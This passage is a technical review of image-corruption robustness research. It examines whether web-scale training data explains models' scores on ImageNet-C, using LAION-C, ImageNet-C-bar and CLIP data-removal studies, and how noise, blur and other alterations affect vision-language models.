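Training on a billion Instagram images helped with both noise and contrast but hardly at all with glass blur. Spatial frequency can't explain this difference, but the content of the training images may explain part of it. Wang and colleagues define corruption robustness as accuracy on corruptions that are absent from a model's training data. It was reasonable to assume they were absent when researchers trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but training sets of billions of web images may contain them.

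Fanfei Li and colleagues make this case in *LAION-C*. Their benchmark takes its name from LAION, a family of open collections of captioned web images on which many CLIP-style models were trained. The argument has three steps:

1. Web collections already contain noisy, blurred and compressed images.
2. A model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because it has learned those particular corruptions.
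3. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence that the model could handle an unfamiliar corruption.

The presence of corrupted images isn't enough for the conclusion. They must also account for much of the model's score.

### Corrupted images in LAION

Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found images resembling the noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. This shows that LAION contains such images, but not how common they are or how severely they are usually corrupted. The metadata that *LAION-5B* (2022) lists for each image, such as its size and how well it matches its caption, doesn't show this either.

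LAION's construction probably removed many of the most badly corrupted images. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION's creators discarded images that were very small or malformed. They then used CLIP to compare each image with its caption and dropped the weakest matches, about 90% of the pairs. If a photograph is too noisy for CLIP to recognise the dog in it, it will probably match a caption about a dog poorly and be removed. A blurred picture whose caption mentions the blur has a better chance of being kept.

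The remaining collection has about 5.85 billion pairs, so a corruption that affects one image in a thousand would still appear in almost 6 million.

### Feature distance and difficulty

To measure how unfamiliar each test is, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the outputs of a neural network, here a CLIP encoder. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average outputs for the two sets and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ their covariance matrices, then

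$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The FID between LAION and ImageNet-C is about 40, compared with about 70 for LAION-C, so ImageNet-C resembles LAION more closely. But FID compares whole datasets, and a model can learn from a small part of one. Suppose an encoder has a single output that averages 0 for clean images and 10 for noisy ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. The FID between a clean training set and a noisy test set is then 100. If 1% of the training images are noisy, the FID falls only to about 98, although the model may have seen millions of noisy images. FID also depends on differences in subject matter, so without the FID between LAION and clean ImageNet photographs, it is hard to tell how much of the 40 comes from the corruptions.

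Li and colleagues also used difficulty as a sign of unfamiliarity. Models' scores levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with only 16 broad categories but varied widely on LAION-C. In a separate comparison of nine models pretrained on LAION's English images, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on LAION-C and averaged about 10 on other common robustness tests.

However, a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues set the strength of each distortion so that, at the highest level, either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess. They therefore built in much of LAION-C's difficulty. Equally strong versions of the ImageNet-C corruptions might also have spread the scores out.

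The two tests still mostly agree about which models are better. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests. Agreement should be weaker if ImageNet-C scores reflected only familiarity with its corruptions, although general accuracy could also explain some of it.

### The six LAION-C distortions

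Li and colleagues wanted distortions too artificial to be common even on the web. They applied six, each at five levels, to 4,368 ImageNet validation images from 16 categories such as dog, boat and chair.

| Distortion | Change to the image | Weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the image as short, bent line segments | 224 to 60 columns of segments |
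| Glitched | shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions, shifted by 8% to 200% of the image width |
| Luminance Checkerboard | makes the squares of a 14-by-14 grid alternately lighter and darker | brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 levels |
| Geometric Shapes | covers the image with overlapping figures | 150 to 1,000 figures, hiding 62% to 93% of the object |
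| Stickers | pastes on patches from other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches, hiding 66% to 92% of the object |

Nineteen people each classified 600 distorted images, apparently 300 for each of two distortions. The "best human" average of 55.2% therefore combines the top scores of different people and is not one person's score on the whole test.

The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. EVA-G is a very large vision transformer and the best model on the test. ViT-H was trained on LAION's English image-text pairs and then on ImageNet, while ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. Random guessing would give 6.25%.

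| Distortion | Average human | Best human | EVA-G | ViT-H | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 28.0 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 20.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 23.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
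| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 19.9 |

EVA-G's lead over people comes entirely from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. The best human scored higher on the other three distortions, although the 1.7-point difference on Vertical Lines could easily be chance with 300 images per person.

These results weaken the worry that motivated the benchmark. If the distortions really are new to the models, familiarity can't explain why EVA-G scores 48 points higher than ResNet-50 on them, when the gap on clean ImageNet photographs is only about 9 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input in general.

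Web-scale data also doesn't seem to be the main reason for EVA-G's success. It was pretrained on about 30 million images, far fewer than ViT-H. However, it learned to reproduce the outputs of a CLIP model, so it benefited indirectly from the web images CLIP was trained on.

Familiarity may also affect scores on LAION-C. EVA-G was pretrained to fill in hidden patches, which resembles recognising an object behind stickers or shapes, and Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may explain the high scores on covered images. Some models may also use the background still visible when stickers cover nearly all of the object. The models' mistakes often fall on different images from people's, with agreement of only about 0.15 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical patterns of errors.

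### What fine-tuning proves

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions destroy the information needed to recognise the object. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on about 336,000 distorted ImageNet training images and retested it on the benchmark.

| Distortion | Before, all levels (%) | After, all levels (%) | Before, strongest level (%) | After, strongest level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
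| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 19.4 | 90.0 |

Even the strongest version of Vertical Lines leaves enough information to classify at least 90% of the images, so nearly all of ViT-H's original errors on it were avoidable. The strongest Mosaic leaves enough to classify at least 48%. This experiment can't show whether the fine-tuned model's remaining errors on Mosaic come from lost information or imperfect training.

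The paper reports conflicting figures for two other distortions. For Geometric Shapes, its main table gives ViT-H 64.4% before fine-tuning, but the level-by-level results average 12.3%. For Stickers, the two figures are 24.6% and 45.4% before fine-tuning, and 67.4% and 61.0% afterwards. In the paper's full results, two versions of BEiTv2 also score about 12% on Geometric Shapes and much higher on Stickers, while every other model listed scores higher on Geometric Shapes. Li and colleagues may have combined results from different versions of the two distortions. Until someone resolves the conflict, the size of the fine-tuning gains on these distortions is unreliable, as are model comparisons that depend on these results.

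Fine-tuning on examples of Vertical Lines raised ViT-H's accuracy on the strongest version of that corruption from 19% to 90%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.6 points. If web images contained equally direct examples of noise or blur, training on them could raise ImageNet-C scores a great deal.

### Augmentations and the corruptions they resemble

Researchers had already found a smaller version of the familiarity problem in data augmentation, the practice of altering training images to make a model more robust. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* whether augmentations help mainly with corruptions that look like them.

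They first needed a measure of similarity between two ways of changing an image. They describe a change $t$ by its average effect on the last hidden layer $\hat f$ of a trained network:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

The minimal sample distance then finds the closest match to a corruption $c$ among a large sample $A$ of augmentations:

$$d = \min_{a\in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\right\rVert$$

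Measuring familiarity by the closest match in the training data, rather than by an average, can change the result. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. Error stayed low until the share of noisy training images had fallen almost to zero, but the distance between the average training change and the average test corruption grew steadily as that share fell. FID depends partly on the same kind of difference between averages, so it could rate a corruption as unfamiliar even when a model has seen enough examples to learn it.

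*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports a similar result for blur. A convolutional network trained only on clean images was about 20% accurate on strongly blurred ones. Blurring 10% to 20% of its training images raised that accuracy to more than 80%.

Mintun and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, networks tended to make fewer errors when the corruption resembled their training augmentations (the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6). Even augmentations that use no blur filter can resemble blur. Averaging several shifted copies of a picture looks like motion blur, and augmentations that did this greatly reduced errors on motion blur. Excluding the exact test corruptions from training, as Hendrycks and Dietterich ask, is therefore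 not enough to keep the test fair.

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test how well augmentations work on unfamiliar corruptions. They designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. The ten include checkerboards, concentric waves, several kinds of patterned noise, and distortion like that of light passing through water. They chose severities that gave an ordinary ResNet-50 about the same average error on both tests, so that a harder test would not be mistaken for a less familiar one.

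| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Noise patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

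Every method helped less with the new corruptions. Training on noise patches lost almost all of its benefit, while DeepAugment with AugMix, which changes images in much more varied ways, kept more than half. The DeepAugment with AugMix network was trained with different settings from the others, so its exact gains are less certain.

### Web pretraining on unfamiliar corruptions

ImageNet-C-bar also tests the web-data argument. The Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101 has an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar. Few Instagram photographs are covered in checkerboards or concentric waves, yet the network does nearly as well on these as on blur and fog. This is some of the best evidence that web pretraining does more than familiarize a model with particular corruptions.

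There may still be a small familiarity effect. Three networks trained on ImageNet alone (a small transformer, ResNeSt and EfficientNet-B0) had error rates 2 to 3 percentage points lower on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, while the Instagram network's was 1 point higher. A version of EfficientNet-B0 trained with Noisy Student, a method that adds unlabelled web images and strong augmentation, had an error rate 3.6 points lower than the ordinary version on ImageNet-C, but only 1.2 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar. The augmentation could explain this smaller advantage as well as the web images could. Mintun and colleagues did not test the ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, so the effect of the Instagram images alone is unknown.

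### Removing images from pretraining

The most direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to remove the relevant images from the training data and retrain the model. Researchers have done this for drawings and paintings, which CLIP recognises much better than ImageNet-trained networks do.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet and removed the 8.3 million that were more similar to sketches in a test set than any ImageNet training image was. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A typical ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%, so close matches explained little of CLIP's advantage.

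In a later experiment, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style from the training data and got a very different result (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. At least 6.4% of the images in the earlier experiment's pruned collection were still renditions. CLIP could have learned what a sketch looks like from these, even without close matches to the test images.

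They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs, and compared it with CLIP trained on 57 million random LAION images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets after they removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
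| Same total, including 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they were left out of its training data, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

Neither experiment removed noisy, blurred or foggy photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of image, but corruptions may behave differently. A sketch replaces an object's texture and colour, while mild noise leaves both largely intact, so a model may depend less on similar training images to recognise a mildly noisy photograph than a sketch.

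The equivalent experiment for corruptions would train one model on web images without, for example, noise and another on an equally large random sample, then compare their errors on each corruption type. Deciding which images to remove would be the hard part, because many good photographs have slight grain and many portraits have a sharp face in front of a blurred background. A strict classifier could keep only clearly clean images, as it did for photographs, but this would discard most of the collection.

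Comparisons between existing collections are a poor substitute, because the collections differ in much more than their share of corrupted images.

### What familiarity predicts for each corruption type

If familiarity explains the gains from web data, those gains should be largest for corruptions that are common on the web. These studies did not measure how common each type is, so any prediction relies on guesswork. Fog, low contrast and enlarged low-resolution pictures are probably common, and the Instagram images helped a lot with all three. Few photographs look like the results of ImageNet-C's glass blur or elastic transformation, and the Instagram images helped little with those.

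Other results fit the familiarity explanation less well. Out-of-focus and shaky pictures must be far more common on Instagram than pictures with coloured impulse noise, yet pretraining helped more with impulse noise than with defocus or motion blur. JPEG compression is nearly universal online, but pretraining on Instagram images helped less with it than with noise, fog or contrast. That could be because ImageNet's own photographs are also JPEG files, so training on ImageNet alone already exposes the network to JPEG compression.

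The results for augmentations suggest that their similarity to a corruption matters more for some corruptions than for others. In Mintun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the rank correlation between distance and error was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but 0.68 for fog, 0.66 for contrast and 0.33 for JPEG compression. Similarity also failed to predict how well AutoAugment worked on fog. Glass blur behaved more like noise than like a blur, and noise patches closely matched it. This agrees with the earlier finding that noise training helps with glass blur much more than with other blurs.

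Familiarity with one corruption also doesn't necessarily carry over to another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet images with either blur or noise. Tuning on either corruption hardly changed its accuracy on the other. Training on a web collection full of blurred photographs may therefore not improve a model's accuracy on noisy images.

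More direct evidence on noise counts against a strong effect of web data. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) ranked 1,174 pretrained models by ImageNet accuracy with and without added Gaussian noise. CLIP transformers held their rank less well than transformers trained on labelled images, although CLIP was trained on far more web images.

Kim and colleagues attribute CLIP's extra errors on noisy images to preprocessing. Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed number $s$, so noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma/s$. CLIP uses a smaller $s$ than many supervised transformers, which makes the noise up to 1.91 times as strong. But the division scales the image itself by the same factor, and training can adjust the first layer's weights to compensate. Their proof concerns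 the largest possible change in the output, so it doesn't establish that preprocessing causes the extra errors.

Their results also show that accuracy on noisy images can change a lot without any new photographs. Three versions of the same transformer, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K, were 60.9%, 71.2% and 74.5% accurate on the noisy images, although their clean accuracies differed by only about 3 points. The versions differ in training recipe, which here affected accuracy on noisy images more than many changes of dataset do.

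### Common corruptions at high severity

A corruption can be common on the web but still unfamiliar to a model at the strengths ImageNet-C uses. One reason is that software usually shrinks web photographs before models process them. When a photograph 1,120 pixels wide is reduced to 224, each new pixel is roughly the average of 25 old ones, so independent pixel noise falls to a fifth of its original strength. To match even ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise (0.08) after shrinking, the original would need noise with a standard deviation of 0.40, slightly more than ImageNet-C's highest level. Matching the highest level would take 1.9, almost twice the full range from black to white.

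Shrinking an image also reduces its blur. A defocus disc with a radius of 10 pixels in the small image corresponds to a radius of 50 pixels in the original, and most people would delete a photograph that blurred. Fog and low contrast survive shrinking almost unchanged because they affect neighbouring pixels alike. Training on web images should therefore provide more useful examples of fog and moderate loss of contrast than of heavy noise or blur.

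This fits the large gains on fog and contrast from Instagram pretraining, and CLIP's very low accuracy on severe noise. It also implies that the Instagram network's gains on noise came mostly from general robustness, since strong pixel noise must have been rare in its training images. The calculation doesn't cover every case, because small originals and tight crops need less shrinking, and coarse film grain survives shrinking better than independent noise does.

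Which part of the image is corrupted also matters. Photographers often blur the background and keep the subject sharp. A model trained on many such pictures could learn that blurred regions rarely contain the object in the caption. That association could mislead it on ImageNet-C, where defocus blur covers the whole image. No experiment described here tests this possibility.

Captions limit what a model can learn from badly corrupted images. The evidence from augmentation suggests that a small share of corrupted examples is enough, but those examples had correct labels. On the web, the caption of a badly damaged photograph may not name the object, and when it does, LAION's filter is less likely to keep the pair if the object is unrecognisable.

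## Which corruptions hurt vision-language models

How much a corruption hurts a vision-language model depends on the question. Blur that makes a street sign unreadable matters if the question is what the sign says, but hardly matters if it is whether there is a car. The language model may also guess the answer even when the image is unclear.

### A test with 49 alterations

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered images in 49 ways for *VLM-RobustBench*. They used three strengths for 42 of the alterations and one for the other 7, such as turning the image upside down, which makes 133 settings. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results cover the nine models that answer directly and leave out the two that reason at length first.

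The questions are all multiple choice. MMBench supplies 869, which mostly test perception, and MMMU-Pro supplies 532, which test expert knowledge and offer ten options each. The nine models average 88.2% on MMBench and 36.0% on MMMU-Pro with clean images, and about 41.5% and 24.1% with no image.

Saxena and colleagues correct for questions that a model can answer without the image. They divide the accuracy lost to an alteration by the accuracy that the model gains from having the image:

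$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%$$

This measure, called relative corruption error, differs from the relative CE used for ImageNet-C, which divides by AlexNet's drop in accuracy. A score of 100% means the corrupted image helps the model no more than having no image.

The correction can change which test looks more sensitive. Mild glass blur lowers the score by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro, but these drops are about 17% of the image's contribution on MMBench and 45% on MMMU-Pro.

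The ratio is unreliable when the image contributes little. Qwen3-VL-4B gains only 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro and loses 7.4 to strong elastic distortion. The loss exceeds the gain by only about two questions, though Saxena and colleagues call a ratio above 100% "truly adversarial".

### Losses by type

The table gives the points lost on MMBench at the mild, medium and strong settings. The last column is the average across all nine models, calculated from the results for each family.

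| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Nine models, strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 | 30.7 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6, 4.7, 10.9 | 1.6, 7.2, 13.4 | 11.7 |
| Pixelation | 0.2, 0.4, 6.1 | 0.6, 1.6, 13.0 | 9.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 | 8.5 |
| Glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 | 5.7 |
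| Motion blur | – | 0.7, 3.1, 7.3 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | – |

Saxena and colleagues don't report separate losses for fog or low contrast, but they list the five most harmful alterations for each model at each strength. Neither fog nor low contrast appears in the MMBench lists, so neither can have caused a larger loss than the fifth alteration listed. That fifth loss is at most 2.8 points at the mild setting and 7.3 at the medium one, and it ranges from 5.7 to 12.7 points at the strong one, depending on the model. The same limits apply to Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and defocus blur.

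The limit on contrast is informative because the strong setting keeps just 10% of the original contrast. This matches severity 4 in ImageNet-C, where Inception v3 was 31% accurate. Answering multiple-choice questions is easier than choosing among 1,000 labels, but these models still appear to handle low contrast far better than Inception v3 did. The fog result agrees with Fauzan and Surya's finding that small vision-language models failed only in fog much thicker than ImageNet-C's.

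Darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. One of the benchmark's tables lists a 4.0-point loss for the Qwen3-VL family, but that figure must be too high, because only about 3.1% of the family's answers changed from right to wrong.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models often handle noise well. That is fair for Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, which lose 5 to 6 points to strong shot noise, but InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 lose 12 to 13.

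### Why mild glass blur is worse than strong glass blur

Glass blur does less harm as its nominal strength rises. The only setting listed as changing is the blur width, which increases from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels. If the random pixel swaps stay the same, a wider blur smooths away more of the ragged detail they create, which may explain the reduced harm. This would fit Yin and colleagues' finding that a low-pass filter helps with glass blur.

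Saxena and colleagues suggest instead that the swapped pixels disrupt the vision transformer's image patches. That could explain why glass blur is harmful, but not why more blur helps. They didn't test either explanation.

They also conclude more broadly that how severe an alteration looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Comparing mild glass blur with strong darkening is weak evidence for this, because they chose the strengths separately for each type. Comparing strengths within a type is fairer. The drop in score did not rise steadily with strength in 30% of the combinations of model and alteration on MMBench, and in 56% on MMMU-Pro. If strength made no difference, the figure would be about 83%. Many of the exceptions could be chance, since most mild settings lowered the score by a point or less.

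### Enlarged, warped and flipped images

On MMBench, upsampling lowers every model's score more than any other alteration does, by up to 33.9 points. This is surprising, because enlarging a picture six times doesn't remove any detail. Saxena and colleagues blame the artefacts of interpolation, the process that fills in the new pixels.

However, they don't explain how the enlarged picture reaches the model. If the software crops it back to its original size, only 1/36 of the scene remains, which could easily lower the score by 30 points. Shrinking it instead should do little harm. The upsampling result is therefore weak evidence about interpolation until someone checks this step.

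The evidence on elastic distortion is clearer, but the loss depends heavily on the distortion's strength. In both families in the table, strong distortion lowers scores by about 25 points and mild distortion by less than 1.

Turning the picture upside down lowers the score by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. Unlike the usual corruptions, these changes can alter the correct answer. Mirroring swaps left and right, and inverting the colours makes a question about an object's colour misleading. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers, so some responses marked wrong may accurately describe the altered picture.

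### Larger models in the same family

The next table compares model sizes on MMBench. The average drop, calculated from the RCE, covers all 133 settings. The mean corruption error (mCE) uses Gemma 3 as the reference instead of AlexNet, and the last column divides each model's error on clean images by Gemma 3's.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Worst drop (points) | Average drop (points) | mCE (%) | Clean error relative to Gemma 3 (%) |
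|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 26.3 | 1.9 | 77.5 | 79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 30.2 | 2.5 | 70.8 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 29.4 | 1.7 | 62.9 | 63 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 98.3 | 93 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 81.2 | 74 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 29.4 | 2.7 | 92.0 | 91 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 79.2 | 78 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 33.9 | 2.1 | 78.2 | 79 |
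| Gemma 3 12B | 85.3 | 32.1 | 2.8 | 100 | 100 |

The worst drop does not consistently shrink as models get larger. With 869 questions, a drop of 30 points has a standard error of about 1.7, so most of the differences within a family could be due to chance. The average drop is a little smaller in the largest model of each family, but Qwen3-VL-8B does worse than the 4B version. Qwen3-VL-30B is a limited test of scale because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

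Qwen3-VL's improvement looks much larger when measured by mCE, but the mCE is almost the same as the relative clean error. Most of the 133 settings do little harm, so the mCE mainly reflects how often the model is wrong on unaltered images.

Zoom blur was one of the corruptions on which ResNeXt-101 improved least when it was trained on a billion more photographs, and performance on it doesn't improve steadily with model size here either. Strong zoom blur lowers the scores of the three Qwen3-VL models by 9.6, 12.3 and 10.9 points. Mild glass blur lowers them by 7.0, 8.2 and 5.6 points.

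On MMMU-Pro, image corruption hurts larger Qwen3-VL models more. On average, the smallest of the three models gains 0.5 points, the middle one loses 0.5, and the largest loses 2.1. The benefit of having the image also grows with model size, from 7.1 points to 11.4 and 17.0, so larger models have more to lose when the image is damaged.

Extra reasoning doesn't reduce the damage from corruption. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length scores 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, compared with 35.2% for the version that answers directly, but corruption lowers its score by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the direct version. On MMBench, the average drop is 3.0 points for the reasoning version and 2.5 for the direct one.

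### Reading text and recognising objects

Noise and blur do much more harm in other studies. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name the main object in photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard recognition dataset. It used seven corruptions chosen because they were known to affect vision-language models, and left out fog and contrast. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of tasks, including questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and mathematical reasoning about pictures (MathVista).

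The table gives the points lost. The two LLaVA-NeXT columns are both for 7-billion-parameter versions but come from different studies, so the corruption strengths may differ. A dash means there is no result.

| Corruption type | LLaVA-NeXT, objects | LLaVA-NeXT, text | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, text | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.1 | 4.7 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Impulse noise | 9.1 | – | – | – |
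| Shot noise | 8.3 | – | – | – |
| Defocus blur | 7.3 | 12.3 | 23.7 | 5.1 |
| Motion blur | 3.6 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 5.0 |
| Snow | 1.2 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Fog | – | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Gaussian noise does more harm than defocus blur when LLaVA-NeXT names objects, but less when it reads text. Blur can merge the thin strokes of letters, but it usually leaves a large object recognisable. Fog does the least harm in every column that includes it.

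To find where the errors begin, Chandhok and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the output of LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder. Gaussian noise lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 11.8 points, from 97.3% to 85.5%, almost the same drop as in the model's written answers. The damage is therefore already present in the encoder's output, and the language model doesn't correct it.

### The highest severity

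*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested corruptions modelled on ImageNet-C at severity 5. It reports results for groups of corruptions, with one type chosen for each image, so fog's effect can't be separated from that of the other weather corruptions. The table shows how many points Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost to each group when it had ordinary fine-tuning rather than the paper's new training method.

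| Test | Clean score | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 83.1 | 28.4 | 22.9 | 14.0 | 19.6 |
| GQA, everyday scenes | 60.2 | 12.9 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| MMMU, expert knowledge | 50.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| TextVQA | 81.8 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 10.9 | 22.9 |
| OCRBench, reading text | 82.3 | 50.6 | 62.4 | 13.7 | 35.3 |
| ChartQA, reading charts | 83.0 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 20.1 | 37.8 |

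Noise and blur hurt the model more than weather and digital corruptions do on all six tests. On text and charts, they cut its score by more than half.

Severe noise also removes most of a newer model's advantage. On clean MMBench images, Qwen2.5-VL scores 83.1% and the older LLaVA-1.5 scores 64.0%. Under severe noise, they score 54.7% and 54.2%. Under weather corruptions, Qwen2.5-VL still leads by 12 points.

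Parikh and colleagues' method trains a model to restore damaged image features inside the network. It improved every result at severity 5, though for Qwen2.5-VL the gains were usually much smaller than the losses from corruption. The model's MMBench score under noise rose from 54.7% to 57.7%, but some of that gain was not specific to noise, since its clean score also rose by 1.4 points. GQA was an exception, where weather corruptions lowered the score by 5.5 points and the method raised it by 7.6, although the clean score also rose by 4.4.

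### Degraded images that raise scores

Xing and colleagues found that degraded images sometimes improve a model's answers, and they call this the visual-quality paradox. All five corruptions raised LLaVA-1.5's MathVista score, from 23.3% to an average of 24.4%. Fog raised LLaVA-NeXT's score from 26.5% to 30.7%.

Most of the gains are small. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 24% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gain of 1 point could easily be chance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scores far higher on MathVista (61.6% on clean images), did not improve under any corruption on any of the tests. The paradox may therefore occur mostly in weak models that make little use of the image. Saxena and colleagues' mild settings also raised some scores, but the average gains were below half a point.

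Xing and colleagues suggest that degrading an image helps a model ignore irrelevant detail. They measured LLaVA-1.5's attention on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and found that it became more concentrated as images got worse. But concentrated attention may be on the wrong part of the picture, and they didn't test whether changing the attention directly affects accuracy.

Running image-restoration software on the damaged pictures before giving them to the model had mixed results. On TextVQA, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy under motion blur from 61.4% to 70.3%, but slightly lowered it under defocus blur, from 54.2% to 53.9%. Some of the other restoration results look like software faults. For example, Qwen2.5-VL scores exactly 0% on ScienceQA's image questions after every restoration, although even random guessing would get some right.

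### Reasons for the different rankings

Severity explains part of the disagreement between these studies. The strongest Gaussian noise in Saxena and colleagues' benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.38 at ImageNet-C's severity 5. Their strongest defocus blur has a radius of 5 pixels, compared with 10 in ImageNet-C. Their shot noise is closer to ImageNet-C's, because its light level falls to the severity 4 value. This may be why shot noise appears so often among the most harmful alterations. Their results confirm that stronger shot noise harms performance much more, but none of these studies compared the two severity scales on the same model.

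The format of the question also affects how much accuracy a model loses. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested InternVL3 on bird species. Under strong Gaussian blur, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the model's features fell from 69.4% to 40.0%, but the model's multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. Choosing among a few options can therefore hide a large loss of detail. The pattern was reversed for Qwen2.5-VL on aircraft, where the same blur lowered accuracy on true-or-false questions from 89.6% to 61.7%, while the linear classifier lost only 7 points.

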